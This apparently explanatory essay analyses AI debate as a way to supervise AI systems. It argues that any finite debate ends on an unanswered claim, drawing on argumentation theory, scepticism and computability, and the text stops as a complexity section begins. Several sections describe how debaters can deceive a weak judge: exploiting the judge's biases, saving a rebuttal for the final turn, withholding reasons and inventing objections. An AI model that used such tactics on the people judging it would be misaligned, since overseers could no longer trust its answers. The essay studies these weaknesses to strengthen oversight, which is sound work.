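# Why any finite debate between AI systems ends on an unanswered claim, and when that matters

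## What is AI debate, and which of its claims go unanswered?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check on their own. Two systems answer a question and take turns arguing over their answers before a judge who knows less than either of them, and the judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems. A system debates a copy of itself repeatedly and is rewarded only for winning. If the judge's verdicts favour true answers often enough, the system should learn to give true answers. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

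Debate was proposed to address a limit on human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, for a machine to copy. There are other tasks they cannot perform but can judge, and Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. Some answers, however, have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms may be mistaken in ways the person also misses, so those criticisms need criticism too, and so on. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until the person has enough information to decide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives much the same motivation, that a weak judge does better with an opponent's criticism than with the answer alone.

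### The rules

The simplest version has five:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names one winner.
5. Each debater tries to make its own chance of winning as large as possible, and one side's win is the other side's loss.

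The judge also needs an instruction for choosing the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", which doesn't specify how to treat a claim that nobody had time to answer. Later experiments have used narrower instructions. Under one judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from AI judges, Alice wins if her original final answer is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

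The rules don't require either debater to defend a falsehood, though experimenters often assign one to lie so they can test whether the honest one wins. Debaters are supposed to stay honest because, according to the paper's central claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in this game. The paper offers only some early evidence for this claim and presents it as something to test in each setting. The claim is about how hard it is to lie compared with refuting a lie, but the opponent has no chance to refute a lie in the final statement, however easy that would have been.

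### Where should I go on vacation?

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could end there, because Alice could win only by naming the best place. If she named any other, Bob would name a better one and win. But the judge favors Bali at first because it sounds warmer, then favors Alaska when Alice says that "Bali is out since your passport won't arrive in time", which the judge had not considered. Bob replies, "Expedited passport service only takes two weeks."

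The printed example stops at that point, on a statement to which nobody replies.

Irving and colleagues say that a debate like this should continue until the debaters reach a statement that the human can judge correctly. They use "correctly" in an unusual sense, to mean that the other debater resigns because it does not believe one more statement would change the human's mind. They explicitly reject stopping when the judge feels ready. After "Bali", the judge may have felt quite sure because they had forgotten about the passport. After the passport was mentioned, they may have felt equally sure of Alaska because they had never heard of expedited service. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the same rule for ending a debate. Irving and Askell (2019) retell the story in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with debaters called Red and Blue,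 and their version ends because Red "fails to think of additional points".

A debater may fall silent because it believes no reply would work, because it cannot think of a reply, or because the debate has reached its limit on statements. The transcript looks the same in all three cases. The judge can learn much about the last claim from the silence only in the first case, and only if the debater is right that no reply would work.

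Alice and Bob could have continued the vacation debate using only two government web pages. The U.S. Department of State's *Get Your Processing Time* says expedited processing currently takes two to three weeks, not counting up to two weeks for the application to arrive and up to two more for the passport to come back. Alice could therefore have replied that Bob's two weeks could be seven. Bob could then have answered from the Department's *Get Your Passport Fast* that a traveller within 14 days of departure can make an appointment at a passport agency, and Alice could have answered from the same page that appointments may not be available right away. A judge who believes each new statement, and thinks it outweighs the one before, picks Alaska after the third statement, Bali after the fourth, Alaska after the fifth, Bali after the sixth and Alaska after the seventh.

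### Zero-sum scoring and optimal play

A game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains the other loses. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, write the payoffs out for a debate with a fixed judging procedure: if the procedure sides with the first debater with probability *p*, the first debater's expected payoff is *p* and the second's is 1 − *p*. When Alice wins 70% of the time she gets 0.7 and Bob gets 0.3. (These add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the sum zero and changes nothing about how anyone should play.)

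Debate sets the debaters against each other instead of rewarding both for honesty, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters rewarded for seeming honest could settle on lies that agree with each other. When their rewards are opposed, Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies.

*Optimal play* means that each debater always finds and makes the statements that serve it best against the best replies. In a debate of fixed length, optimal play can be worked out backwards from the end. The last speaker makes whichever statement most helps its side with the judge. The speaker before that chooses a statement knowing how the last speaker will respond, and so on back to the opening answers. Every earlier choice therefore depends on how the judge treats the final statement. If the judge believed whatever came last, the last speaker would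 win with any answer, and the result of optimal play would be no evidence of which answer was true.

Optimal play allows a debate to be short. The full case for Bali is a tree of every point, every reply to it and every reply to those, far too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path through the tree. If both debaters are strong, each has already steered towards the line that suits it best, so the result on one path is evidence about the rest. For the same reason, a debater cannot change its mind halfway. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" she would have lost, since Bali had already beaten Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice who could never find the right move can still see which of two masters won. They also prove that, in a formal version of debate, optimal play before a limited judge settles every problem in the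 large complexity class PSPACE. The comparison with Go is imperfect because a novice can count the score at the end of a game, whereas the vacation debate ended with an unanswered remark about the passport office.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player would do better by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether they do depends on the game and the judge. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), a short theoretical preprint, gives a model where this can fail. The debaters all know which of two answers is true. They commit to answers one after another and argue only if they disagree. The judge adds up the evidence without considering who selected it. Suppose the true answer is slightly easier to argue for and the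 debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Sornwanee finds that everyone then gives the true answer if the number of debaters is even and the false one if it is odd. Since they all agree, no debate takes place. This is weak evidence about real systems, because it is a toy model and the result depends on how it breaks ties. But it shows that opposed interests and perfect reasoning are not enough by themselves to make debaters tell the truth.

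Theorists also differ over how strong a guarantee to ask for. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, want honesty to be a *dominant* strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that some strategy beats each dishonest one, and that strategy might be complicated and differ from lie to lie. A debater in training can learn one policy that always works much more easily than a separate response to each lie.

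### Unanswered, unanswerable, checkable

If nobody replied to a debate's last claim, it doesn't follow that nobody could have replied, or that the claim is true. The explanation of "correctly judge" quoted above comes close to conflating these, since it starts with the judge being right and ends with the opponent giving up. The three properties need separate names.

A claim is *unanswered* if nobody replied to it in the debate, even if a good reply exists, as it does for Bob's unanswered statement about expedited service.

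A claim is *unanswerable* if no reply would convince the judge. This depends on the judge as well as the claim, and an unanswerable claim can be false. Irving and colleagues raise the case where Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. If the belief is firm enough, nothing Bob says will change it, so the claim is unanswerable before that judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for an AI system exploiting a judge's prior beliefs and biases.

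A claim is *checkable* if the judge can tell whether it is true without either debater's help. OpenAI built a website for a game that relies on such claims. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. The debaters may say anything, including lies, but each may also reveal one pixel, whose colour the website guarantees. Alice says, truthfully, that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to lie, says that the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They narrow the disagreement to a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Bob's side gives no answer, and none is needed because the judge can see the pixel's colour. The honest side usually won in informal play, though Irving and colleagues left a formal test for later.

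Silence is also informative in this game. If Alice asserts the colour of a pixel without revealing it, and Bob knows she is lying, he can win by revealing the pixel. If he doesn't, the judge can take his silence as an admission that she told the truth. This inference works only if Bob would have had a decisive reply to a lie and still had a turn in which to make it.

An unanswered last claim can be harmless when the judge can check it, but otherwise it can decide the debate. Irving and colleagues note that debating a coin flip isn't useful if the coin is never revealed. Suppose that in such a debate Alice says heads, Bob says tails, and Alice uses the final statement to add that Bob admitted to her beforehand that it was heads. Bob would deny this if he had another turn, and the judge can't check the coin or the conversation. If the judge gives Alice's claim any weight at all, it decides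 the debate, and it would have done so even if the coin had landed tails.

The same sentence can fall on either side of this line, depending on what the judge can check. A judge with a web browser and a departure date can look up Bob's "two weeks", notice the postage, and reach the right verdict without another reply from Alice. A judge who has only the transcript has to decide whether to trust Bob. Experiments often limit the judge in this way. For example, the prompt quoted earlier from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* rules out search, calculators and running code for everyone involved.

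A judge that can check the last claim may still get the answer wrong, because that claim may not settle the question. The original paper's one machine experiment illustrates this. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one committed to the true label and the other to a false one. They then took turns revealing six pixels in total to a judge that saw nothing else. Neither could lie about a pixel. The judge, an image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when it saw six chosen in debate. The liar still won on 11.1% of the images using only true pixels, so the judge could be certain of the last pixel and still be wrong about the digit. The cat's eye example worked better because the two sides had first narrowed their dispute to a single pixel that would settle it.

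Checks can also go wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person questioning a single AI system as running a series of tests, and its guarantees depend on how often a test passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a test incorrectly. On that view, checkability is a matter of degree, and a last claim that a tired judge can probably verify falls between the pixel and the hidden coin.

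Recent theoretical work tries to design debates so that the judge can check the final claim directly, as with the pixel. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob either objects that the breakdown is too fragile or picks one piece to dispute. They repeat this a set number of times, and then a human judges the last remaining piece without hearing a reply to it. The protocol depends on the human being able to judge that piece, and on the original question being divisible into pieces so that a small error in any one of them doesn't change the answer.

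## How does the argument from endless rebuttal run?

If a debate ends on a claim the judge can't check, the obvious remedy is to let the other side reply. The argument from endless rebuttal is a reason to doubt that this helps, however many replies the rules allow. It has five premises:

1. Whatever one debater claims, the other could give a further rebuttal that the judge would find convincing.
2. A finite debate has a last claim.
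3. Nobody challenged the last claim.
4. The verdict on the opening answer depends on whether the last claim stands.
5. The judge cannot settle the last claim alone.

The verdict therefore rests on a claim that nobody has tested.

Premises 2 and 3 are trivial. Any finite list of statements has a last one, and a reply to it would have to come after it. If the debaters speak simultaneously, the final round contains two last claims, and neither gets a reply. Bob might guess Alice's final claim and attack it in advance, but she hears the attack and can say something else.

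Premises 2 to 5 are enough for the conclusion as worded, but premise 1 makes it troubling. Without premise 1, the last claim might have gone unanswered because it had no good answer, so another turn would have changed nothing. Premise 1 rules this out, which means that another turn would have let the other side rebut the claim, and by premise 4 the verdict might have changed too. Philosophers similarly worry about whether a person must answer every objection before believing something, but a person can suspend judgment, whereas the judge in a debate has to name a winner.

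### Denying a premise

Premise 1 is about what convinces the judge, which may differ from what is true. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, separates the two in an online essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He starts from the optimistic assumption that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it. But he allows that every argument, even a good one, may have a "pseudo-defeater", which is wrong but convinces the judge at first. If every bad argument has a defeater and every argument has a pseudo-defeater, premise 1 is true.

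Denying premise 1 means holding that some claims are unanswerable. Demski debated this at length in the comments with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. The premise has to cover very many claims for the argument to succeed. Suppose Bob has ten possible rebuttals to Alice's opening claim, and she has convincing replies to nine of them. If Bob plays optimally, he uses the tenth and wins, and a longer debate would end the same way.

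Denying premise 4 means the verdict has some other support. Alice might have ten separate reasons for choosing Alaska, so losing the argument about the passport would weaken her case only a little. But premise 4 is true by design in protocols that narrow the dispute to a single piece, like the one from Li and colleagues. The judge could also refuse to count the final statement, since nobody had a chance to answer it. But if the debaters know this rule, they will treat the statement before it as the last one, and any reply to that statement won't count.

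Denying premise 5 means claiming that the debate can end on something the judge can check, like the pixel in the photograph of the cat. The complexity proofs for debate rely on this claim.

### Five claims, then six

The verdict in Alice and Bob's passport dispute changed with each new statement. A simple rule gives the same pattern for any chain of rebuttals: a claim stands unless another claim that stands rebuts it. A claim that nobody has rebutted therefore stands. The table applies the rule to a chain of five claims, and again after Bob adds a sixth.

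| Claim | Speaker | After five claims | After six claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time. | Alice | Stands | Falls |
| 2. Expedited service takes only two weeks. | Bob | Falls | Stands |
| 3. With postage it could take seven. | Alice | Stands | Falls |
| 4. A passport agency can see urgent travellers in person. | Bob | Falls | Stands |
| 5. The agency may not have an appointment in time. | Alice | Stands | Falls |
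| 6. An agency nearby has one free tomorrow. | Bob | | Stands |

The judge works backwards from the last claim. After five claims, claim 5 stands because nobody has rebutted it, so claim 4 falls, claim 3 stands, claim 2 falls and claim 1 stands, which rules out Bali. Bob's sixth claim reverses all of these results, although it directly rebuts only claim 5. In general, if there are *n* claims in the chain, claim *k* stands when *n* − *k* is even, so the opening claim stands when *n* is odd and falls when *n* is even.

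Bench-Capon, in *Dilemmas and Paradoxes*, compares this pattern to table tennis, in which the server wins a rally with an odd number of shots. Alice, like the server, makes all the odd-numbered claims, so her opening claim survives exactly when she speaks last. If premise 1 is true, neither debater runs out of rebuttals, so a limit of six statements guarantees that Bob wins, whether or not the traveller can get a passport in time.

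If Bob had no convincing sixth claim, however, Alice would win whether the limit was six claims or sixty.

### Arguments and attacks

Computer scientists have a standard way of working out which claims survive a dispute. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to explain an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His first example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says the second's government is blocking negotiations because it doesn't recognise his own. The second replies that neither government recognises the other. The first answers that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify his own in not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, Dung says, the first speaker has successfully made his case. The second speaker could easily have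 replied, however.

Dung's framework contains only a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, so it leaves out their content. A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers, and the argument is then *acceptable* with respect to that set. Dung gives several standards for deciding which arguments to accept together, and two of them matter here.

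The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. The judge builds it by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and so on until nothing is left to add. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) describes this as a model of the most sceptical kind of reasoning.

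A *stable extension* is a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. It divides all the arguments consistently into accepted and rejected.

In the chain of five, a judge building the grounded extension first accepts claim 5, because nothing attacks it. Claim 5 attacks claim 4, the only attacker of claim 3, so the judge accepts claim 3, and then claim 1 for the same reason. The accepted claims, 1, 3 and 5, also form a stable extension, because they don't attack each other and they attack claims 2 and 4. Dung proves that the two standards agree and leave only one verdict whenever there is no infinite sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before. A finite chain contains no such sequence, so it has exactly one verdict.

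### A chain with no end

Now suppose that claim 7 rebuts claim 6, claim 8 rebuts claim 7, and so on for ever. Every claim is now attacked, so the judge has no unattacked claim from which to start building the grounded extension, and the extension is empty. A fully sceptical judge therefore accepts neither the opening claim nor any of the rebuttals.

There are exactly two stable extensions. If a stable extension includes claim 1, it must leave out claim 2, which attacks claim 1. But it has to attack every claim it leaves out, and only claim 3 attacks claim 2, so it must include claim 3. By the same reasoning, it must include all the odd-numbered claims. If a stable extension leaves out claim 1, it must include claim 2, and likewise all the even-numbered claims. One extension consists of everything Alice says and the other of everything Bob says, and the pattern of attacks favours neither.

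Limiting the debate's length hides this tie. The judge rules out Bali after 1,001 claims and allows it again after 1,002. The verdicts never settle, so a long debate of this kind gets no closer to a final answer than a short one.

Dung's framework leaves out some things a real judge could use. There is a fact about whether the traveller can get a passport in time, even if the debaters can argue about it forever. Attacks in the framework also either succeed or fail, while a real judge could give them partial weight. If a judge gave each new rebuttal half the weight of the one before, the judge's confidence would settle at some level, but later rebuttals would barely change it, and premise 1 would be false.

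Demski proposed breaking the tie by scoring each statement separately. A debater would gain one point for a convincing rebuttal and lose two if the opponent then convincingly rebutted it. He made the penalty larger than the gain because the last statement can't be rebutted. Suppose that each statement has a 10% chance of being the last, and that the opponent always exposes a lie if the debate continues. With a penalty of one point, a lie earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so lying is better than conceding. With a penalty of two, a lie loses 0.8 points on average.

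Shah objected that this fails if every claim has a convincing rebuttal. A liar could open with a falsehood, and the honest debater might concede rather than expose it, for fear of losing two points to a dishonest reply. He argued that in this worst case no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions could make honesty the only equilibrium, because the debaters can see only that every statement, honest or dishonest, has a convincing reply. Demski agreed that nothing would distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one if the debaters were clever enough. The odd and even claims are tied in the same way.

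Debaters can rebut each other endlessly with only a few claims if those claims form a circle. In one of Bench-Capon's examples, John says that Mary's statement is false and Mary says that John's is. You can consistently believe either of them, but not both. Then Robin joins them. John now calls Robin's statement false, Robin calls Mary's false and Mary calls John's false, so there is no consistent way to choose whom to believe. If three claims in a debate formed a circle like this, Bob's second reply would have to be Alice's opening claim. A judge can end such circles by forbidding the debaters to repeat a claim, but this rule doesn't help if they keep finding new ones.

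### Endless, unbounded or merely long

When people say an argument could go on forever, they may mean one of three things. They may mean that every chain of rebuttals can be extended, so rebuttal is endless, as in premise 1. They may mean that every chain eventually ends but no single length is enough for all of them, so rebuttal is unbounded. Or they may mean only that rebuttal is long, and that some length would be enough but the debate stopped before reaching it.

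The argument shows that every debate stops too early only if rebuttal is endless. If rebuttal is unbounded but always finite, any fixed length is too short for some debates. If it is merely long, a longer debate would have been enough. Dung's theorem applies in these last two cases because neither involves an infinite sequence of attacks. The full set of arguments therefore has one verdict, which a truncated debate may not match.

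John Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* describes this difference as one between justified and warranted beliefs. A belief is justified at a given time if the reasoning done so far supports it. It is warranted if it would be justified once all possible relevant reasoning was complete. A truncated debate can provide only justification. When rebuttal is long or unbounded, there is still a final result that the debate can get right or wrong, but an endless chain of rebuttals never reaches one.

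Unbounded rebuttal is the hardest of the three to picture, but a mathematical example from Andrews and San Mauro translates easily into a debate. In his first reply, Bob picks a whole number, which sets the maximum number of statements left in the debate, including that reply. If he picks 7, the debate ends within seven statements, while if he picks a million, it may take a million. Every debate therefore ends, but a limit of 100 statements fixed in advance is too short if Bob picks a large enough number and the debate uses all the statements he allowed. A limit would work if it were set after he picked.

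The example depends on Bob having infinitely many possible replies at a single turn. If every turn offers only finitely many, and no chain is endless, then Kőnig's lemma guarantees that some finite length is enough for every chain. Real debates usually limit the size of each statement, which makes the number of possible statements finite. With 100 available characters and 200 characters per statement, for example, there are 10^400 possible full-length statements. Under such a limit, rebuttal on any one question must be either endless or bounded, although harder questions may still need longer debates. An endless chain would also have to repeat a statement eventually, but perhaps not within the judge's lifetime.

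A long but finite chain of rebuttals can do as much damage in a particular debate as an endless one. Suppose the full chain about the passport has nine claims, and nobody can answer the ninth. Alice makes the odd-numbered claims, so the ninth is hers and her opening claim stands. If the debate stops after six claims, Bob wins, though three more claims would have corrected the verdict. If it stops after seven, Alice wins as she should, but only because the seventh claim is also hers.

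Shah considers a mixture of these cases. If the longest possible chain is shorter than the debate, he argues, the honest debater always reaches a point where no convincing dishonest reply exists, and honesty is the only equilibrium. If most chains end quickly but some never do, honesty is usually the better strategy, but a dishonest one can sometimes do equally well. It is hard for the judge to tell which kind of chain a debate is following, because the first six statements of a nine-claim chain can look exactly like the first six of an endless one.

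## Must every objection be answered before a claim is justified?

The worry that an argument has no natural place to stop is much older than AI debate. The classic statement is in Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of Greek scepticism from about 200 AD. It sets out five "modes", or patterns of argument for making someone suspend judgment on any question. Philosophers call them the Agrippan modes, after the earlier sceptic Agrippa.

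Two of the modes raise a doubt: people disagree about the question, or a thing looks different depending on who is looking at it. Anyone who tries to settle the doubt then runs into one of the others:

- **Regress.** The proof needs a further proof, which needs another, without end.
- **Circle.** The proof depends on the thing it was meant to prove.
- **Hypothesis.** The arguer stops somewhere and asks everyone to take that point for granted.

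Sextus applies them to a dispute about whether the things we perceive or the things we think are true. Suppose you try to settle a question about something you perceive. If you appeal to another perception, that one is in dispute too, which starts a regress. If you appeal to a thought, you have to confirm it, either with more thoughts (another regress) or with a perception (a circle).

Sextus argues hardest against stopping at an assumption, which seems the obvious way out. Your opponent has just as much right to assume the opposite. If your assumption is true, you make it look suspicious by assuming it when you could have proved it, and if it is false, so is the foundation of your argument. And if assuming something counts as proving it, you could simply assume the conclusion. The encyclopedia article *Agrippa (c. 50 BCE–c. 150 CE)* adds a point from the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius,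 that people do not agree on what to take for granted.

*Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* points out that none of the modes of regress, circularity and hypothesis can force anyone to suspend judgment on its own. For example, someone facing a regress could stop at an assumption if the mode of hypothesis didn't rule that out.

In his regress, Sextus demands a reason for every claim, whether or not anyone has objected to it, while a debater in a rebuttal chain needs one only when the opponent attacks. But the last claim of a truncated debate is much like a hypothesis, because the judge has to grant it without further argument and the other side might have claimed the opposite with equal confidence.

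### The dialectical tier

Logic textbooks usually define an argument as some premises and a conclusion. The philosopher Ralph Johnson calls these the "illative core" and thinks an argument is incomplete unless it also has a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer replies to objections and deals with rival positions.

Johnson's reason is that people argue to persuade each other rationally. If the listeners know of a good objection, they shouldn't accept the conclusion until they have heard the reply. *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* gives John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* as an example. Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion is assuming their own infallibility. He then considers the objection that a government assumes no more infallibility in banning an error than in anything else it does, and replies that it assumes much more.

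Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, sees much merit in this view. A strong argument can have a false conclusion, and both sides of a question can have strong arguments, so the premises and conclusion alone don't settle much. She also cites the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who interviewed 160 people about the causes of school failure, unemployment and reoffending. Half of them couldn't state any objection to their own view, so an arguer who mentions no objections may be unable to think of any.

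But Govier saw that Johnson's requirement might never end. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, lays out her objection in steps:

1. Every argument needs a dialectical tier.
2. The replies in a dialectical tier are arguments.
3. So every dialectical tier needs a dialectical tier of its own.
4. So every argument needs infinitely many of them.

Nobody can give infinitely many arguments, so on this account nobody has ever finished an argument. Govier later called the result "a staircase that mounts forever". She had already considered judging the replies by their premises and conclusions alone, which would stop the regress at the second step. She found this unsatisfactory because a reply can be a good argument and still face objections. That possibility was the reason for wanting a dialectical tier.

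### Which objections count?

Johnson later answered that only the best kind of argument, the "paradigm case", needs a dialectical tier. He added that whatever stops people from demanding a proof of every premise should also stop them from demanding a defence of every reply. This answer is fair but incomplete, because Sextus would still ask what stops people from demanding a proof of every premise.

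Most of the other answers limit the number of objections an arguer has to meet. Govier distinguishes an Exhaustive Case, which answers every objection anyone has raised so far, from a Good Case, which answers only the significant ones. An objection is significant if it would defeat the argument were it correct, or if the audience takes it seriously, even if the arguer thinks it is silly. Either kind of case can be complete one day and incomplete the next, because a reader may think of a new objection that it has to answer. Govier accepts that arguing may go on indefinitely.

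In *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations*, Johnson (1999) distinguishes writing an argument from revising it. A writer can't be expected to foresee every possible objection, but once people have raised objections, the writer should answer all the serious ones. One reply is enough for everyone who makes the same objection. The writer doesn't have to answer someone who merely asserts that a premise is false, because a serious objection must include reasoning.

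Jonathan Adler denies that arguers have a duty to answer every objection. He thinks such a duty would be too burdensome, and that an arguer with good reason to think an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why. Aikin replies that this is enough for the arguer but not for the listener. An expert may know that a novice's worry is groundless, but it would not be rational for the novice to accept the expert's conclusion until the expert explains why. That seems right, and a debate judge is usually in the novice's position.

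Aikin also argues that any solution to the old regress of reasons should work for the regress of replies. Foundationalists hold that some reasons, such as experiences, need no supporting argument. Coherentists hold that a whole system of beliefs can support its parts. Infinitists accept that every finite argument is incomplete and that people stop for practical reasons: "We grow tired, bored, or hungry, and we let it go." Foundationalism most resembles ending a debate on a checkable claim, because in both cases the argument is meant to stop at something that needs no further argument.

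### Innocent until challenged

The philosophers Michael Williams and Robert Brandom defend a *default-and-challenge* view, on which a claim counts as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it. "I have ten fingers," for example, needs no supporting argument. A sceptic cannot start a regress by repeatedly asking "how do you know?", because a challenge needs a reason too.

If this is right, an unanswered claim can still be justified. The judge may reasonably accept Bob's remark about expedited passports, even though nobody has examined it. The sceptic's mistake was to treat every claim as unjustified until someone has defended it.

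Defenders of the view still have to explain how people can be justified in believing things they have never looked into. Ziobrowski, in *Struktury uzasadniania*, thinks Williams's account is valuable but doubts that it correctly describes how justification should be structured. Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, argues that Brandom's account doesn't allow "entitlement recovery", in which a person regains entitlement to a belief they had given up. For example, you might believe that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then give up the belief when you learn that Tweety is a penguin. If you then learn that Tweety has a jetpack, you should be entitled to the belief again. A judge following a chain of rebuttals constantly needs to restore entitlement in this way.

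Aikin also separates replies that restore the original reason for a claim from replies that supply a new one. The jetpack supplies a new reason to think Tweety can fly, since Tweety still can't fly just by being a bird. Bob's fourth claim in the passport dispute also supplies a new reason, because the passport agency gives the traveller another way to get a passport but doesn't make the post any faster. The simple rule for rebuttal chains wrongly marks Bob's claim about two-week service as standing again, when only his case for Bali has recovered.

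The default-and-challenge view faces a more serious difficulty when the people raising challenges want to win. It works well among people who mention the doubts they have and don't invent others. Debaters paid or trained to win have reasons to withhold doubts they have or invent ones they don't.

Such a debater can withhold a reason. Alice and Bob may both know that the traveller's employer has cancelled all leave. This counts equally against Alaska and Bali, so neither debater gains by mentioning it, and the judge hears no challenge to the assumption that there will be a vacation. Opposed interests help bring out a missing reason only when that reason favours one side. Bob may also save his best objection for the final statement, when Alice can't reply.

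A debater who can produce plausible reasoning for anything can also satisfy Johnson's rule that an objection must come with reasoning. Govier's test has a similar weakness. If an objection is significant because the audience takes it seriously, then rewarding a debater for convincing the judge also rewards them for making bad objections significant. Govier was sensibly concerned that arguers might be biased about which objections to their own views matter. Her test protects against a lazy arguer, but a dishonest objector can exploit it.

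In a debate, some claims stand unless challenged, such as Alice's description of the colour of a pixel she doesn't reveal. The opponent's silence supports such a claim only if the opponent had a motive and a turn to challenge it.

### Justified now, warranted later

As John Pollock uses the terms, a belief can be *justified* even if many possible objections to it haven't been considered. To be *warranted*, it must be able to survive all possible objections, including those nobody has raised yet.

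In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock gives the example of dropping his keys. He is justified in expecting them to fall without first ruling out a tornado that might carry them off, though he would have to retract the prediction if he learned of one. This is close to the default-and-challenge view, except that in *Justification and Defeat* Pollock requires some reasoning in support of the belief. That reasoning isn't sufficient on its own, because the same person may also have produced an argument that defeats it.

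Further reasoning can make a belief unjustified, even without new evidence. Suppose the judge has read the passport office's web page but hasn't added the mailing time to the processing time. The judge is justified in believing that two weeks is enough until they add the two.

Pollock used the rule for rebuttal chains to work out which beliefs survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock's System* explains that he also required the beliefs that a belief directly rests on to be undefeated. His rule therefore allows the recovery that Schaefer wanted.

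### Being right without knowing it

A reasoner might reach the warranted answer and keep it forever without ever being able to say that the question was settled. The logicians E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each made this idea precise in 1965, in the same issue of a journal.

An ordinary decision procedure gives one answer and stops. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens if the procedure may revise its answer any finite number of times. Write *f*(*x*, *y*) for its guess about question *x* at stage *y*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For each question, the guesses must eventually settle on the correct answer, but no one has to be able to tell when they have settled. Mathematicians now call a question of this kind *limit computable*. Gold studied such guessing as a model of learning. Schubert (1974) explains that Gold's machines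 produce a sequence of guesses that settles on a correct description of some function.

We can make a series of guesses about whether a given computer program ever halts. At stage *y*, we run the program for *y* steps and guess "yes" if it has halted by then and "no" if it hasn't. If the program halts at step 1,000, the first 999 guesses are "no", which is wrong, and every later guess is "yes". If it never halts, every guess is "no", which is right. The guesses settle on the truth after at most one change.

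Suppose you have seen 999 guesses of "no". You can't tell whether the program will eventually halt, because a program that halts later and one that never halts would both have produced these guesses. A million more wouldn't settle the question, since the program could still halt one step later. If the guess changes to "yes", you can announce the answer, because the program has halted and the guess won't change again. But if the program never halts, you can't confirm that from the guesses, even though every one of them is correct.

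Even a cleverer reasoner could not have a method that tells, for every program, when the guesses have settled, though this is often possible for particular programs, such as obvious endless loops. If a method always announced eventually, and never wrongly, that the guesses had settled, you could wait for the announcement, read off the current guess, and know whether the program halts. No procedure can do that for every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing.

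Putnam also considered procedures that change their answer at most a fixed number of times. The halting example shows that such a limit helps little. Its answer can change only once, but the reasoner still doesn't know whether that change is yet to come. A judge who knew that a debate could contain at most one more convincing rebuttal would have the same problem.

Putnam took some comfort in the fact that if you always act on the latest guess, you will make only finitely many mistakes. That guarantee is useful to someone who can keep acting and correcting their mistakes, but much less useful to a debate judge, who gives one verdict at a stage that somebody else may have chosen.

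## Do the complexity proofs for debate escape the argument?

A debate can stop after a limited number of statements and still produce the right verdict on very hard questions. Irving and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a formal version of debate, and later papers have strengthened the result. Every debate in these proofs ends on a claim that nobody answers, and the verdict depends on that claim, so premises 2, 3 and 4 of the argument from endless rebuttal are true of these debates. Premise 5 is false, because the rules lead the debaters to a final claim that the judge can check.

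### What a limited judge can decide

In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need, a problem is a family of yes-or-no questions. For example, "Is this number prime?" is one problem, with a separate question for each number.

A problem is in the class *P* if a computer can answer its questions in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof would take far longer. Large sudoku puzzles are an example, since checking a completed grid is much easier than completing one.

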